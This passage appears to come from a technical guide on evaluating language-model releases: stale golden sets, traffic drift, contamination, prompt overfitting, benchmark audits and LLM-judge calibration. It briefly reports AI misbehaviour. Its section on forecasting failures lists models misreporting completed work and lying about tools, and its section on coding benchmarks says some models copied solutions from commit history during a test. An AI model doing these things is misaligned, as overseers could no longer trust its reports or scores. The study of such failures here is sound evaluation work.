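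Golden items for a document-based assistant often store the document along with the question. If the document and the reference answer are both out of date, the answer still matches the document, so the item still fairly tests whether the model can read it. But the item doesn't test whether the production system finds the current version.

### When the product changes under the test

Test items for web agents, models that operate websites for a user, can quickly become invalid as the websites change. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) found that 47% of the tasks in an older collection were invalid or had outdated reference solutions. In *WebFovea* (2026), 13 of 100 reference answers no longer matched the live site or used a different definition of the quantity, such as global warming potential over 20 years rather than 100. Another 16 tasks used sites that the researchers' network couldn't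 reach.

These faults can change a score a lot or hardly at all. *Back to Basics* (2026) removed 107 of the 643 tasks in WebVoyager, a test on live websites, because they were outdated or impossible from the researchers' network. This raised the same agent's score from 60.3% to 69.2%. On a second test, removing 20 of 300 tasks raised it only from 25.7% to 26.1%. Both versions of a model usually fail an impossible task, so in a release gate it mostly shrinks the difference between their scores. The damage is greater when a tool changes and only one version knows the new tool, because the outdated items then favour the other version.

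Removing tasks can also let a team inflate its own system's score. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) describes how different groups repaired the same test. One excluded 55 tasks as impossible, though many were only difficult. Another changed a request for a five-star cookie recipe to one rated at least 4.5, which is much easier to find. A team should write its rule for removing items before it sees the candidate's results, and the rule can't be that the candidate fails the item.

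### What two-year-old conversations could still predict

OpenAI measured how using old requests affects an evaluation's accuracy. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took 100,000 conversations from WildChat and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write a new final reply to each. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, whose users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats. An LLM judge counted several kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies, and the researchers compared the rates with those in ChatGPT's production traffic. They repeated the test with recent production conversations.

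Error here is the larger of the predicted and actual rates divided by the smaller. The average was 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent traffic. If the true rate is 100 failures per 100,000 replies, an error of 2.44 means a forecast of 244 or 41, and 1.75 means 175 or 57. WildChat's error may be larger because its data is older, but people who volunteer their chats in exchange for free access may also differ from ordinary ChatGPT users.

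In June 2026, Sheahan and Carroll's *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* extended the comparison to five models. The old conversations were still fairly good for predicting failure rates, with a correlation of 0.65 between predicted and actual rates across failures whose frequencies spanned four orders of magnitude. They even triggered a failure that didn't exist when people wrote them, GPT-5.1's use of web search as a calculator, at about the rate seen in production. Many failures seem to depend on the model and on ordinary requests that haven't changed much.

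The forecasts were worst for six agent-related categories, including misreporting completed work, promising to work in the background and lying about tools. Sheahan and Carroll report errors there about 37 times those in the other categories. WildChat contains little that resembles agent work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user turns, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

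The figure of 37 is better evidence of where the forecasts failed than of how badly they failed. The smallest possible error on the scale above is 1, so six categories with errors 37 times larger would average at least 37. But the same post gives an average error of 3.6 for the eight misalignment categories, which include those six. The two numbers must therefore use different measures, and the post calls the 37-fold figure a "raw" multiplicative error without defining the term.

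A release gate also has to identify which of two models will fail less, which takes more than a roughly correct failure rate. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but far from reliable. The study tested only one kind of ageing, because the requests were old but the replies were new and the judge applied current criteria. Outdated reference answers therefore couldn't affect the results. A golden set from 2023 with its original answers could do much worse.

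### Variation within one deployment

Traffic can also change within weeks. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly misbehaviour rates while each model was in use and compared that variation with the change from one model to the next. For the median category, the rate varied more within a deployment than between adjacent ones, but among the largest changes, above the 75th percentile, the change of model mattered more.

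Users may not be the only cause of the weekly swings, because OpenAI also updated system prompts and made other adjustments during each deployment. Chance probably contributed too. The GPT-5.1 sample had about 200,000 conversations over four weeks, so a failure that occurs five times per 100,000 replies would appear only two or three times a week.

Williams and colleagues list other reasons traffic shifts, including world events, new connections to outside tools, seasons, and privacy changes that alter which conversations a team may sample. They conclude that the most recent traffic may predict best, although a longer window gives broader coverage. Each sample for a golden set should be spread over several weeks, because a hundred requests from one Tuesday may reflect an outage or a school deadline.

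### Dating items and plotting scores by age

To find outdated items, the team should record for each item the date of the request, the date someone last confirmed the reference answer, and what the answer depends on, such as a policy, a price or a tool version. When the refund policy changes, the team can search for every item that depends on it. *WebFovea* recommends storing a dated screenshot as evidence for each answer, so that a later reviewer can see whether the fact changed or the original answer was wrong.

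*The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) sets out a maintenance policy for a test of web research. The test's creators listed 23 web addresses and 20 tasks that depend on data from websites, and committed to checking them by hand at regular intervals. They will switch to automatic checks only after the results consistently match those of the manual checks.

Once the items have dates, the team can group them by age and plot the candidate's lead over the incumbent in each group. In the refund example, the candidate would lead on refund items last confirmed before the policy change and trail on those confirmed after it. The lead is more useful than either score alone because older items may be easier, which would raise both models' scores.

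Such a plot can't identify the cause by itself. A candidate may do badly on correct new items because its own knowledge is out of date. *Are LLMs Prescient?* generated questions from daily news and found that performance fell as models' training data became outdated. High scores on old items can also come from leaked answers or from repeated tuning on those items.

### Relabelling a sample and testing fresh requests

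The team can find out whether reference answers are wrong by relabelling a random sample of items. Someone who knows the product writes the current answer to each item without seeing the old answer or either model version's reply. If 8 of 100 sampled answers are outdated, the 95% interval for the whole set is about 4% to 15%. Even if none of the 100 are outdated, 3% of the whole set could still be, which could change the measured difference between the two versions by up to six points.

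When few answers are outdated, errors in the check can distort the estimated share. Suppose 8% of answers are outdated, and a lookup tool misclassifies 10% of both outdated and current items. It would flag $0.08\times0.90+0.92\times0.10=16.4\%$ of items as outdated, about twice the true share. The team can use such a tool to decide which items to check first, but a person should confirm each change.

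Relabelling can't detect a change in the mix of requests. To detect one, the team samples new production requests each month, writes current answers for them, and runs the same two versions on both the new sample and the golden set. For example, if the candidate leads by 5 points on 200 old items and trails by 9 on 200 new ones, and the versions' outcomes differ on 20% of items in each set, the two results differ by 14 points with a standard error of about 4.4. That gap is too large to attribute to chance. Concept drift explains it if correcting the old answers closes the gap; otherwise, the requests themselves have probably changed.

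Running one fixed model version on every monthly slice also helps. If its score falls on fresh requests but holds steady on the golden set, the traffic has become harder for it. The steady score makes it less likely that a provider has changed the model without announcing it.

### Finding items that no longer separate versions

A test item that every version of a model passes can't show that one version is worse. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close together to distinguish and near the highest score anyone has reached. Of the 60 benchmarks they studied, 29 had high or very high saturation. The share was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

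Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth models, $s_1-s_5$, with its standard error:

$$S=\exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{SE}\right)^2\right]$$

The standard error uses the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself, so that very large benchmarks don't dominate the analysis. With scores of 95% and 92%, the index is 0.93 for 100 items and 0.48 for 10,000. Akhtar and colleagues found less saturation in larger benchmarks, but part of that result comes from the formula. A release team can skip the index and use the paired test, which makes better use of the items.

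Saturated items do the most harm when the gate uses a fixed threshold. If every version passes the same 60 of 100 items, a version whose pass rate on the other 40 falls by 10 percentage points loses only 4 points overall, so a rule that blocks drops of more than 5 points would not block that version.

*Item response theory*, a method from educational testing, measures how well each item separates test-takers. For a model of ability $\theta$, the chance of passing an item is

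$$P(\theta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta-b)}}$$

Here $b$ is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a model passes half the time, and $k$ is its *discrimination*, how steeply the chance of passing rises around that point. The item's information about ability is $k^2P(1-P)$, so an item that a model passes half the time gives about 13 times as much information as an equally discriminating one it passes 98% of the time.

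Estimating these numbers takes many models. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) used results from 192 models. They split the models in half and checked whether the 25 most discriminating items in one half also discriminated well in the other. On one benchmark, these items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the second half. Adding assumptions that rule out extreme values raised this to 68%.

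A product team with ten past releases can use a simpler measure. For each item, the team compares how often the result changed between releases with how often it changed between repeated runs of one release. If the result changed in 8 of 20 release comparisons but only 1 of 20 repeat runs, the item helps tell releases apart. If it also changed in 8 of the 20 repeat runs, the item is just noisy. Items whose results never change can move to a separate suite that runs less often, except those that test for a serious failure, such as showing one customer another's address. Those should stay in the main suite and block a release if they fail.

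Stronger models fail some test items more often than weaker models do. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used this pattern to find wrong reference answers in seven benchmarks. Among the 200 most suspicious items, excluding those with no clear answer, 95% had wrong reference answers. A simpler ranking, by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the reference answer, reached 91.5%. An LLM judged which answers were wrong based on other strong models' opinions, so errors that strong models share could inflate both figures. Most of the errors they describe dated from the benchmarks' construction, but an outdated answer would produce the same pattern. For items about a company's own refund policy, the method works only if the models are given the current policy.

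### Keeping a frozen set and a refreshed one comparable

If a team never changes its golden set, it can compare this month's score with last year's, but the items go out of date. Replacing old items keeps the set current but makes scores harder to compare over time, because 84% on one set of items may represent better or worse performance than 84% on another.

A release decision doesn't need a frozen test set, as long as the candidate and the incumbent both answer the current items. Comparisons over time matter for spotting small losses that build up over many releases. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes two ways to link tests, through common items or through common test-takers. As an example of the second, suppose version A scored 84% on the old set and its successor B scored 80% on the new one. The team reruns A on the new set and gets 76%, so the new set is 8 points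 harder for A, and B scores 4 points higher than A on the same items.

The team can't rerun A once its provider has retired it, so the team also needs items that appear in both sets. A set of 600 items might have a stable core of 300 and six monthly slices of 50. Each month, a new slice replaces the oldest, so consecutive months share 550 items and sets six months apart share only the core. If two versions differ on 10% of the 300 core items, the standard error of their difference is about 1.8 points. With only 60 shared items, it would be about 4 points, too large to reveal a slow decline. The shared items should cover a range of topics and difficulties and have answers that are unlikely to change.

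METR, which tests what AI systems can do on their own, estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In January 2026, *Time Horizon 1.1* added 73 tasks to the test, removed 15 and updated 53, for a total of 228. METR reran 14 of the 33 models it had tested before; some of the others were no longer available. GPT-5's estimate rose by 55%, while those of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time for the best models' horizon since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. It had also changed its testing software, but found in a separate check that this had a small effect.

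Adding a constant can't correct for a change like this, because strong and weak models moved in opposite directions. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) fitted a line through seven models' horizons on both versions, using a logarithmic scale. The slope was 1.21, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39, so a doubling on the old test corresponds to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. Costa calculates that detecting a slope only 10% away from 1 would take about 31 models. A product team has far fewer model versions to compare, so it should change its test set gradually and, to link the old and new sets, run both on versions with widely different scores.

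How often to check test items depends on how fast their reference answers go out of date. If 1% of reference answers become wrong each month, after six weeks they can shift a comparison between two versions by up to three points. The actual shift will usually be smaller, since both versions often follow the same policy. A change in policy or tools should trigger an immediate check of the items that depend on it, while a monthly or quarterly sample can track slower changes in requests.

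The team should save every model version's replies and archive each version of the test set. Then, when a reference answer changes, the team can regrade the old replies and correct past scores without running retired models. This doesn't work if the team rewrites the request itself, because that makes it a new item that can no longer link versions of the set.

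## Checking for leaked answers and overfitting to the test set

A golden set can cover the right requests with correct, current answers and still score a worse candidate higher because of contamination or repeated tuning on the same items. Rereading the items won't expose either problem.

### How answers reach a model

Public test items usually leak through training data, because AI companies train models on text from the web, which contains copies of many benchmarks. The answer can leak without the question. For example, if a programming test uses old bug reports, a model may have trained on the repaired code or on release notes describing the fix. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists other material that can remain after a company deletes exact copies of test questions: paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions, and training examples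 written by another model.

A private golden set has fewer ways to leak, but the team can still leak it by accident. If the team draws golden items from production conversations and later fine-tunes a model on those conversations, the model will have trained on the test set. An engineer may also copy worked examples from the golden set into the system prompt, which gives the candidate model those answers on every request. Searching the prompt and the training files for each item's text will quickly find verbatim copies.

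A model that can search the web can also find the answers during the test. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six sets of medical questions to Tongyi Deep Research, an agent that searches the web before it answers. On MedMCQA, a set of exam questions, the agent retrieved both the question and its answer about 24% of the time. The researchers estimated that such leaks inflated scores by up to 4%, but that figure comes from a set of only 149 questions, so it amounts to about six questions.

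Some of these leaks may not raise the score, because the agent could have answered those questions anyway. In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes 11 unintended solutions on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research. After Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the model still solved eight of them, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

### When a leak reverses the decision

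Suppose the incumbent's model is older than the leak and scores 70%. The candidate's true pass rate is 68%, but its training data contained 20% of the golden items, and it passes those 95% of the time. Its score is

$$0.80\times68+0.20\times95=73.4$$

The gate shows a 3.4-point gain for a candidate that is actually 2 points worse than the incumbent. If a version has trained on a share $e$ of the items and passes them at a rate $m$ instead of its true rate $p$, its score rises by $e(m-p)$, which is 5.4 points here. A leak of 7.4% of the items, or about 15 in a golden set of 200, would cancel the incumbent's 2-point lead.

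If the incumbent had trained on the same items and also passed them 95% of the time, it would score 75.0%. Its lead would shrink from 2 points to 1.6, but the gate would still select the better version. A leak therefore lets a worse candidate through when the candidate had more exposure to the items than the incumbent. Equal exposure may not cancel the effect completely, because *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models gained more from leaked items if they were larger or had trained on the items more often.

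In *CoEval* (2026), researchers deliberately produced a reversal of this kind. They trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to memorise 200 public science questions and compared it with a stronger model, GPT-4o mini. On the memorised questions, the small model scored 100% and GPT-4o mini scored 84.5%. On 100 fresh questions, the small model scored 74% and GPT-4o mini scored 81%.

With so few fresh questions, the seven-point gap could be due to chance, but the small model's 26-point fall is too large for that. Before the extra training, the small model already scored about 10 points lower on the fresh questions than on the public ones, so memorisation could explain only about 16 points of the fall.

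### Choosing the best of many prompts

When you tune a prompt, the winning score tends to be too high, even though the model's weights don't change and it can't memorise the items. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that the bias comes from using the same items to choose a prompt and to evaluate it. Every score depends partly on chance, and the highest of many scores is usually one that chance has raised, an effect statisticians call the *winner's curse*.

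Suppose a team tries 20 equally good prompts on 200 items, each with a true pass rate of 80%. The standard error of each score is 2.83 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 scores would on average be 1.87 standard errors too high, or

$$1.87\times2.83\approx5.3\text{ points}$$

The errors aren't independent, because all the prompts answer the same items. One prompt can outscore another only on items where their results differ. If each pair of prompts has different results on a share $d$ of the items, the relevant standard error is $\sqrt{d/2n}$, which is 1.58 points when $d$ is 10%. The best prompt's average lead over an equally good incumbent then falls to about 3 points.

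| Prompts tried on 200 items | Average lead by luck, independent errors | Average lead by luck, results differ on 10% of items |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.3 points | 1.8 points |
| 20 | 5.3 points | 3.0 points |
| 100 | 7.1 points | 4.0 points |

Releasing a prompt that is as good as the current one does no harm. But if all 20 prompts were 2 points worse than it, the one with the highest score would still look about one point better on average.

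Real models make similar mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers in pairs. On average, the two models in a pair were both right or both wrong on 85% of images. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 62%.

Repeatedly choosing prompts by their score on the same test items can inflate that score. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. Each round produced four rewrites, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a fixed set of items. With a set of 16 items, the final score on those items was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 other items, while the gap was 1 to 5 points with a set of 256.

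In runs where Hu and Tang tested every rewrite on the 600 items, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites were real improvements. A team with a larger model and better ideas may do better, but it would still have the same statistical problem. Reusing the items also makes the stated error rate of the exact paired test unreliable.

The inflation is limited because an incumbent that won partly by luck also has an inflated score, which makes it harder for the next candidate to beat. In Hu and Tang's runs, the measured gains of later winners were inflated less than one would expect with fresh items. This protects the team from some bad releases, but it may also block good ones.

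It is less clear how often the winner's curse changes a decision. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tuned prompts for 11 models on mathematics and law questions. Reporting the top scorer gave results 1.0 to 3.1 points above the paper's reference on average, and in 67 of 176 cases it gave the wrong answer about whether tuning had beaten the default. But the reference weights the shortlisted prompts almost equally. A prompt that scores 40% counts only about 1.1 times as much as one that scores 30%, so some of the gap is the real advantage of a good prompt over an average one.

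A team can check for overfitting to the test set by choosing the best candidate on one half of the items and measuring it on the other half. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) applied this check to prompts that an optimiser had tried and rejected. The best rejected prompt looked 2.1 points better than the one the optimiser returned, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers chose the prompt on one half and measured it on the other, over 200 random splits.

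After months of tuning, splitting the old items no longer helps, because engineers have read the failures in both halves and written rules for them. The team needs items it has never used for tuning. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and the current instruction on 64 such items removed the average bias, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. A release decision needs the larger sample sizes given in "Confirming the drop in production and the gate's power to see it".

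### Two audits of coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from public Python projects. A model receives a bug report and the code from before the fix, and must write a change that passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gave faulty tests and leaked answers as the reasons for no longer reporting scores on it.

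To look for faulty tests, OpenAI took 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. The most common flaw, in 35.5% of them, was a test that required the repair to be written in one particular way. For example, one test imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a working repair without that function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. Because OpenAI had selected problems that were difficult for a strong model, 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The flawed problems it found make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems.

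OpenAI's evidence of leaks began with GPT-5.2, which solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter that wasn't in its description, and the model's reasoning mentioned the software version that had introduced that parameter. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models for up to 15 turns about each problem, and had a second model check that the strongest examples of recall didn't come from hints in GPT-5's questions. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash all recalled reference repairs or close details of them. Gemini needed only a problem's identification number to do this. OpenAI published examples but not how often each model recalled a repair, so its audit doesn't show which model's score the leaks raised most.

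An overly strict test lowers scores by failing good solutions from any model, while a leak raises the scores of models that trained on the answers. Both can affect the same problem. A model can't work out through skill alone that a hidden test requires the name `get_annotation`, but a model that has memorised the original repair may use it. Correcting the test would remove that advantage on this problem, but the repair would still be in the training data.

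OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, partly because its questioning had found fewer leaks there, none of which included a complete reference repair. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 because of faulty tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a review of the 731 public tasks, in which an automatic filter flagged 286. AI agents reviewed these, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken (27.4% of all tasks). Experienced engineers judged 249 to be broken (34.1%).

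The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The top model must have passed some of the 27.4% of tasks judged broken, because failing all of them would have limited its score to 72.6%. Lenient tests explain part of this. The engineers judged that in 9.4% of tasks the main fault was a test that let incomplete fixes through.

SWE-Bench Pro also had a different kind of leak. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had dropped the benchmark in June because some models copied the solution during the test from the project's commit history, the record of past changes. A team can prevent this by deleting later commits from the test environment, but that wouldn't fix tests that are too strict or too lenient.

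### Searching for traces of a leak

The most direct check is to search the training data for the test items. Many searches look for shared *n-grams*, which are runs of $n$ consecutive tokens. The result can depend on $n$. *HRM-Text* (2026) compared a model's scores on questions with high and low overlap. On the reading test DROP, the difference was significant with runs of 13 tokens but not with runs of 20.

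N-gram searches mostly miss paraphrases. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for tasks equivalent to test items but worded differently. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the equivalent tasks. Data for a late stage of training also contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. These copies remained even though Olmo's makers had run a filter for leaks, an error they have since fixed.

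A team usually can't search a commercial model's training data, so it can only look for signs of leaked answers in the model's replies. One sign is that the model can reproduce a *canary string*, a unique code that a test's creators put in its files. A model that can do this probably trained on those files. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-4's published results left out the benchmark BIG-bench because the model had memorised its canary string.

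A canary code is informative only if it identifies one source. *AgentFairBench* (2026) uses the same code in its public repository and in its private test items, so a model that reproduces it may have trained only on the public files. A separate code for the private items would avoid this ambiguity. The researchers also search for near matches, since a model may change a character when it reproduces the code. A canary can't reveal a leak from a copy that omitted the code, and a model that trained on the code may never write it.

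A *recall probe* hides part of a test item and asks the model to supply it. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) gave six models 513 multiple-choice questions with one wrong option hidden. The models reproduced the hidden text exactly 14.2% of the time on average. When the researchers hid a word of the question instead, the models supplied it 47.4% of the time. The second result is weaker evidence of leakage, because a model can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence.

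A team can measure how much a model can guess by running the same probe on items that no model has trained on. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) did this with newly generated problems and three models from 2026. The models guessed hidden options much less often than on public benchmarks, but still guessed some, which the researchers attributed to patterns in the problems. On a public benchmark, only the part of the guess rate above this baseline suggests a leak.

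A model that can't recite a test item may still have learned how to solve it from a leaked copy. Other probes measure the probability a model assigns to the item's text, but *LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) warns that such signals become unreliable after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for whole attempts at a task instead of for predicting text. The ZebraLogic copies were in reinforcement learning data.

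### Testing on reworded and newer items

Traces of a leak are easy to miss, so the team can measure the leak's effect instead. A *reworded twin* tests the same knowledge or skill as a golden item, but with different words or numbers. A version that relied on memorised wording should do worse on the twin than on the original.

A drop in accuracy on twin questions can have causes other than leaked answers or overfitting. Reddy and Karmakar had GPT-4o rewrite 100 questions to describe key terms indirectly, and average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. When GPT-4o wrote ordinary paraphrases instead, four of the other five models lost between 6 and 14 points, while GPT-4o gained 9. GPT-4o may have scored higher because the wording was its own, or some rewrites may have changed the question.

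Rewording a test problem too heavily tests a different skill. In Sharma and Chopra's *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), top models solved all 80 programming problems in Python but at most about 11% of them in deliberately obscure programming languages. The gap is mainly due to the models' unfamiliarity with those languages and doesn't show that the Python problems leaked.

Twins are most useful for items that a recall probe has flagged. In the worked example, the candidate passes leaked items 95% of the time and would pass their twins 68% of the time. Detecting a drop that large takes only about 25 pairs. Running the incumbent on the same pairs checks whether the twins are harder than the originals. Selecting items because the candidate passed them would bias the comparison, since some of those passes were luck and the candidate would do worse on the twins even without a leak.

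Items written after a model's *training cutoff*, the date its training data end, can't be in those data. Suppose the incumbent's data end in June 2025 and the candidate's in March 2026. If the candidate leads only on items published between those dates, it may have trained on them. It may also know more about events in those months, so the comparison works best on items that test a skill, such as arithmetic, rather than recent facts. The stated cutoff may not cover later stages of training, and an agent with web access can find answers published after the cutoff.

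### Building a fresh parallel set

A *parallel set* consists of new items that the team makes in the same way as the old ones. An early example is ImageNet's second test set, on which models were less accurate than on the first. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues found that newer models lost less accuracy than older ones, and that each extra point on the old images came with about 1.1 points on the new ones. They reasoned that if years of tuning on the old images had caused the fall, newer models should have lost the most, because more tuning had gone into them. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and could recover almost the original accuracy by keeping only the easiest of them.

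Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, took more care to match difficulty. They paid people to write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems modelled on the public benchmark GSM8k, without help from language models. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems, against 4.1 from GSM8k. Two models older than GSM8k, which therefore couldn't have trained on it, did about equally well on both sets.

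Some newer models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k, while the leading models of the time lost little or nothing. Models that assigned higher probability to GSM8k's text tended to lose more, which points to leaks, but there were exceptions, including one of the most overfit models, which didn't assign the text an especially high probability. The researchers suggest that developers may also have overfitted without a leak, by collecting training data similar to the benchmark or by choosing the version of a model that scored best on it.

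A parallel set, meaning fresh questions in the same style as the test, can fail to reveal a leak. In 2026, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on copies or paraphrases of half of MuSR, a reasoning test. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and by about as much on the other half, which the model had not trained on, so a parallel set would have shown no gap. The model's score on a related test didn't rise, but this is weak evidence against wider improvement because that score was near chance.

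How much such a gain matters for a release gate depends on where the test items come from. If the golden set consists of real customer requests, a model that improves on all requests of that kind has improved for those customers. If the gate uses a public benchmark of logic puzzles, the gain may not help any customers.

A parallel set also has to be large. In the worked example, the candidate leads by 3.4 points on the golden set and trails by 2 on fresh items. If the two versions' outcomes differ on 20% of items, each set needs about 850 items to give an 80% chance of detecting that 5.4-point change.

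### Whether fresh items change the ranking

Models have often scored lower on fresh tests but largely kept their ranking, as they did on the new ImageNet images. Reddy and Karmakar's six models also kept their ranking on the indirectly worded questions, but not on the ordinary paraphrases. This is good evidence that leaks and repeated tuning rarely make a weak model look better than a much stronger one.

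A release gate usually compares versions that are only a few points apart, and their ranking is less likely to hold on new data. PNASNet led NASNet by 0.4 points on the old ImageNet images, but the two tied at 72.2% on the new ones. The large size of ImageNet's test set also protected it from overfitting. Mania and colleagues calculate from a standard bound that 50,000 images are enough to score about 257,000 models to within one point, provided that nobody chose the models by looking at the results. A golden set of 200 items is too small to reliably score even one model that precisely.

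Rankings can also change when a leak helps some systems more than others. After Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with another test in its index, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73. The two tests differ in other ways besides their exposure to copying, so the whole change can't be attributed to leaks.

A team can judge the risk from what differs between its two versions. If only the system prompt has changed, both versions use the same model, so leaks in its training data should affect both scores about equally. The danger then is that the team tuned the new prompt on the golden items far more than it tuned the old one. A newer model may have been trained on more of the items, and a candidate that has gained web search may be able to look up the answers.

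The team can reserve a set of test items that engineers never read and run only the final candidate and the incumbent on it. Every decision based on the reserved items still reveals something about them. Mania and colleagues cite work by Blum and Hardt showing that a test set lasts longer if analysts learn only whether a new version beat the previous best. The team can therefore report only a pass or a fail from the reserved set. It can also count the candidates tested on the set and replace the items once engineers have used them to decide what to change.

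## Checking whether the LLM judge still agrees with people

Fresh test items can reveal leaked answers and overfitting, but they don't help if the LLM judge scores the worse version's replies higher. The earlier comparisons, between test build and production or between old and new requests, have the same weakness when an LLM judge does the grading. To check the judge, the team has to compare its grades with people's, and people have to grade some of the candidate's own replies.

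### How a worse candidate gets a higher score

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) treats the judge like a medical test. Careful human graders decide which replies are good. The judge's *sensitivity* is the share of good replies it passes, and its *specificity* is the share of bad replies it fails. A judge that passes every reply has perfect sensitivity and zero specificity, and it gives every version a score of 100%.

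Suppose a team validates its judge on the current model's replies and finds that it fails 95% of the bad ones (sensitivity) and passes 80% of the good ones (specificity). The candidate model makes more mistakes, but its bad replies are longer and more fluent, so the judge fails only 55% of them.

| Per 1,000 replies | Incumbent | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Good replies | 800 | 740 |
| Good replies the judge passes | 760 | 703 |
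| Bad replies | 200 | 260 |
| Bad replies the judge passes | 40 | 117 |
| Judged pass rate | 80% | 82% |

True quality falls by six points while the gate score rises by two.

The same judge might catch 85% of short, obvious errors and 45% of long, fluent ones, whichever version wrote them. If one in eight of the incumbent's errors is long and fluent, the judge's specificity (the share of errors it catches) is 80% on the incumbent. If three in four of the candidate's errors are long and fluent, its specificity on the candidate is 55%. A judge's error rates therefore depend on the replies it grades, so a team can't assume that rates measured on one version hold for the next.

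Validation on the incumbent also made the judge look more accurate than it was. The judge wrongly passed 40 replies and wrongly failed 40, so its pass rate matched the human pass rate exactly. Lee and colleagues show that a judge's raw score is too high when true quality is below a certain point and too low when it is above. For a judge with 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity, that point is 80%, which was also the incumbent's human pass rate.

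### Correcting the score with known error rates

If $\theta$ is the true share of good replies, the judge passes some of the good ones correctly and some of the bad ones by mistake:

$$\text{observed}=\theta\times\text{sensitivity}+(1-\theta)(1-\text{specificity})$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

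$$\theta=\frac{\text{observed}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

For the incumbent, the formula gives $(0.80+0.80-1)/(0.95+0.80-1)=0.80$, which is right. If the team uses the same rates for the candidate, it gets $(0.82+0.80-1)/0.75=0.827$. The candidate's apparent gain grows from 2 points to 2.7, so the correction makes the error slightly worse. With the candidate's own specificity, the formula gives the true value, $(0.82+0.55-1)/0.50=0.74$.

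The denominator, known as *Youden's index*, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that separates good replies from bad no better than chance. Dividing by a small index magnifies any mistake in the assumed error rates.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) measured what happens when a judge's error rates on one version of an agent are used to correct its scores for the next. Three judges graded patches from 20 pairs of successive coding-agent versions on 250 issues from SWE-bench Verified, where tests show whether a patch works. The raw judge scores misstated the difference between two versions by 3.8 points on average. The correction raised that error to 19.5 points and made the comparison worse in 59 of 60 cases. The judges' typical Youden indices on these pairs were only 0.19 to 0.38. The correction multiplied the error by 5.2 for the real judges and by 1.7 for simulated judges whose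 mistakes didn't depend on the version, so some of the extra error came from noise in the estimated rates.

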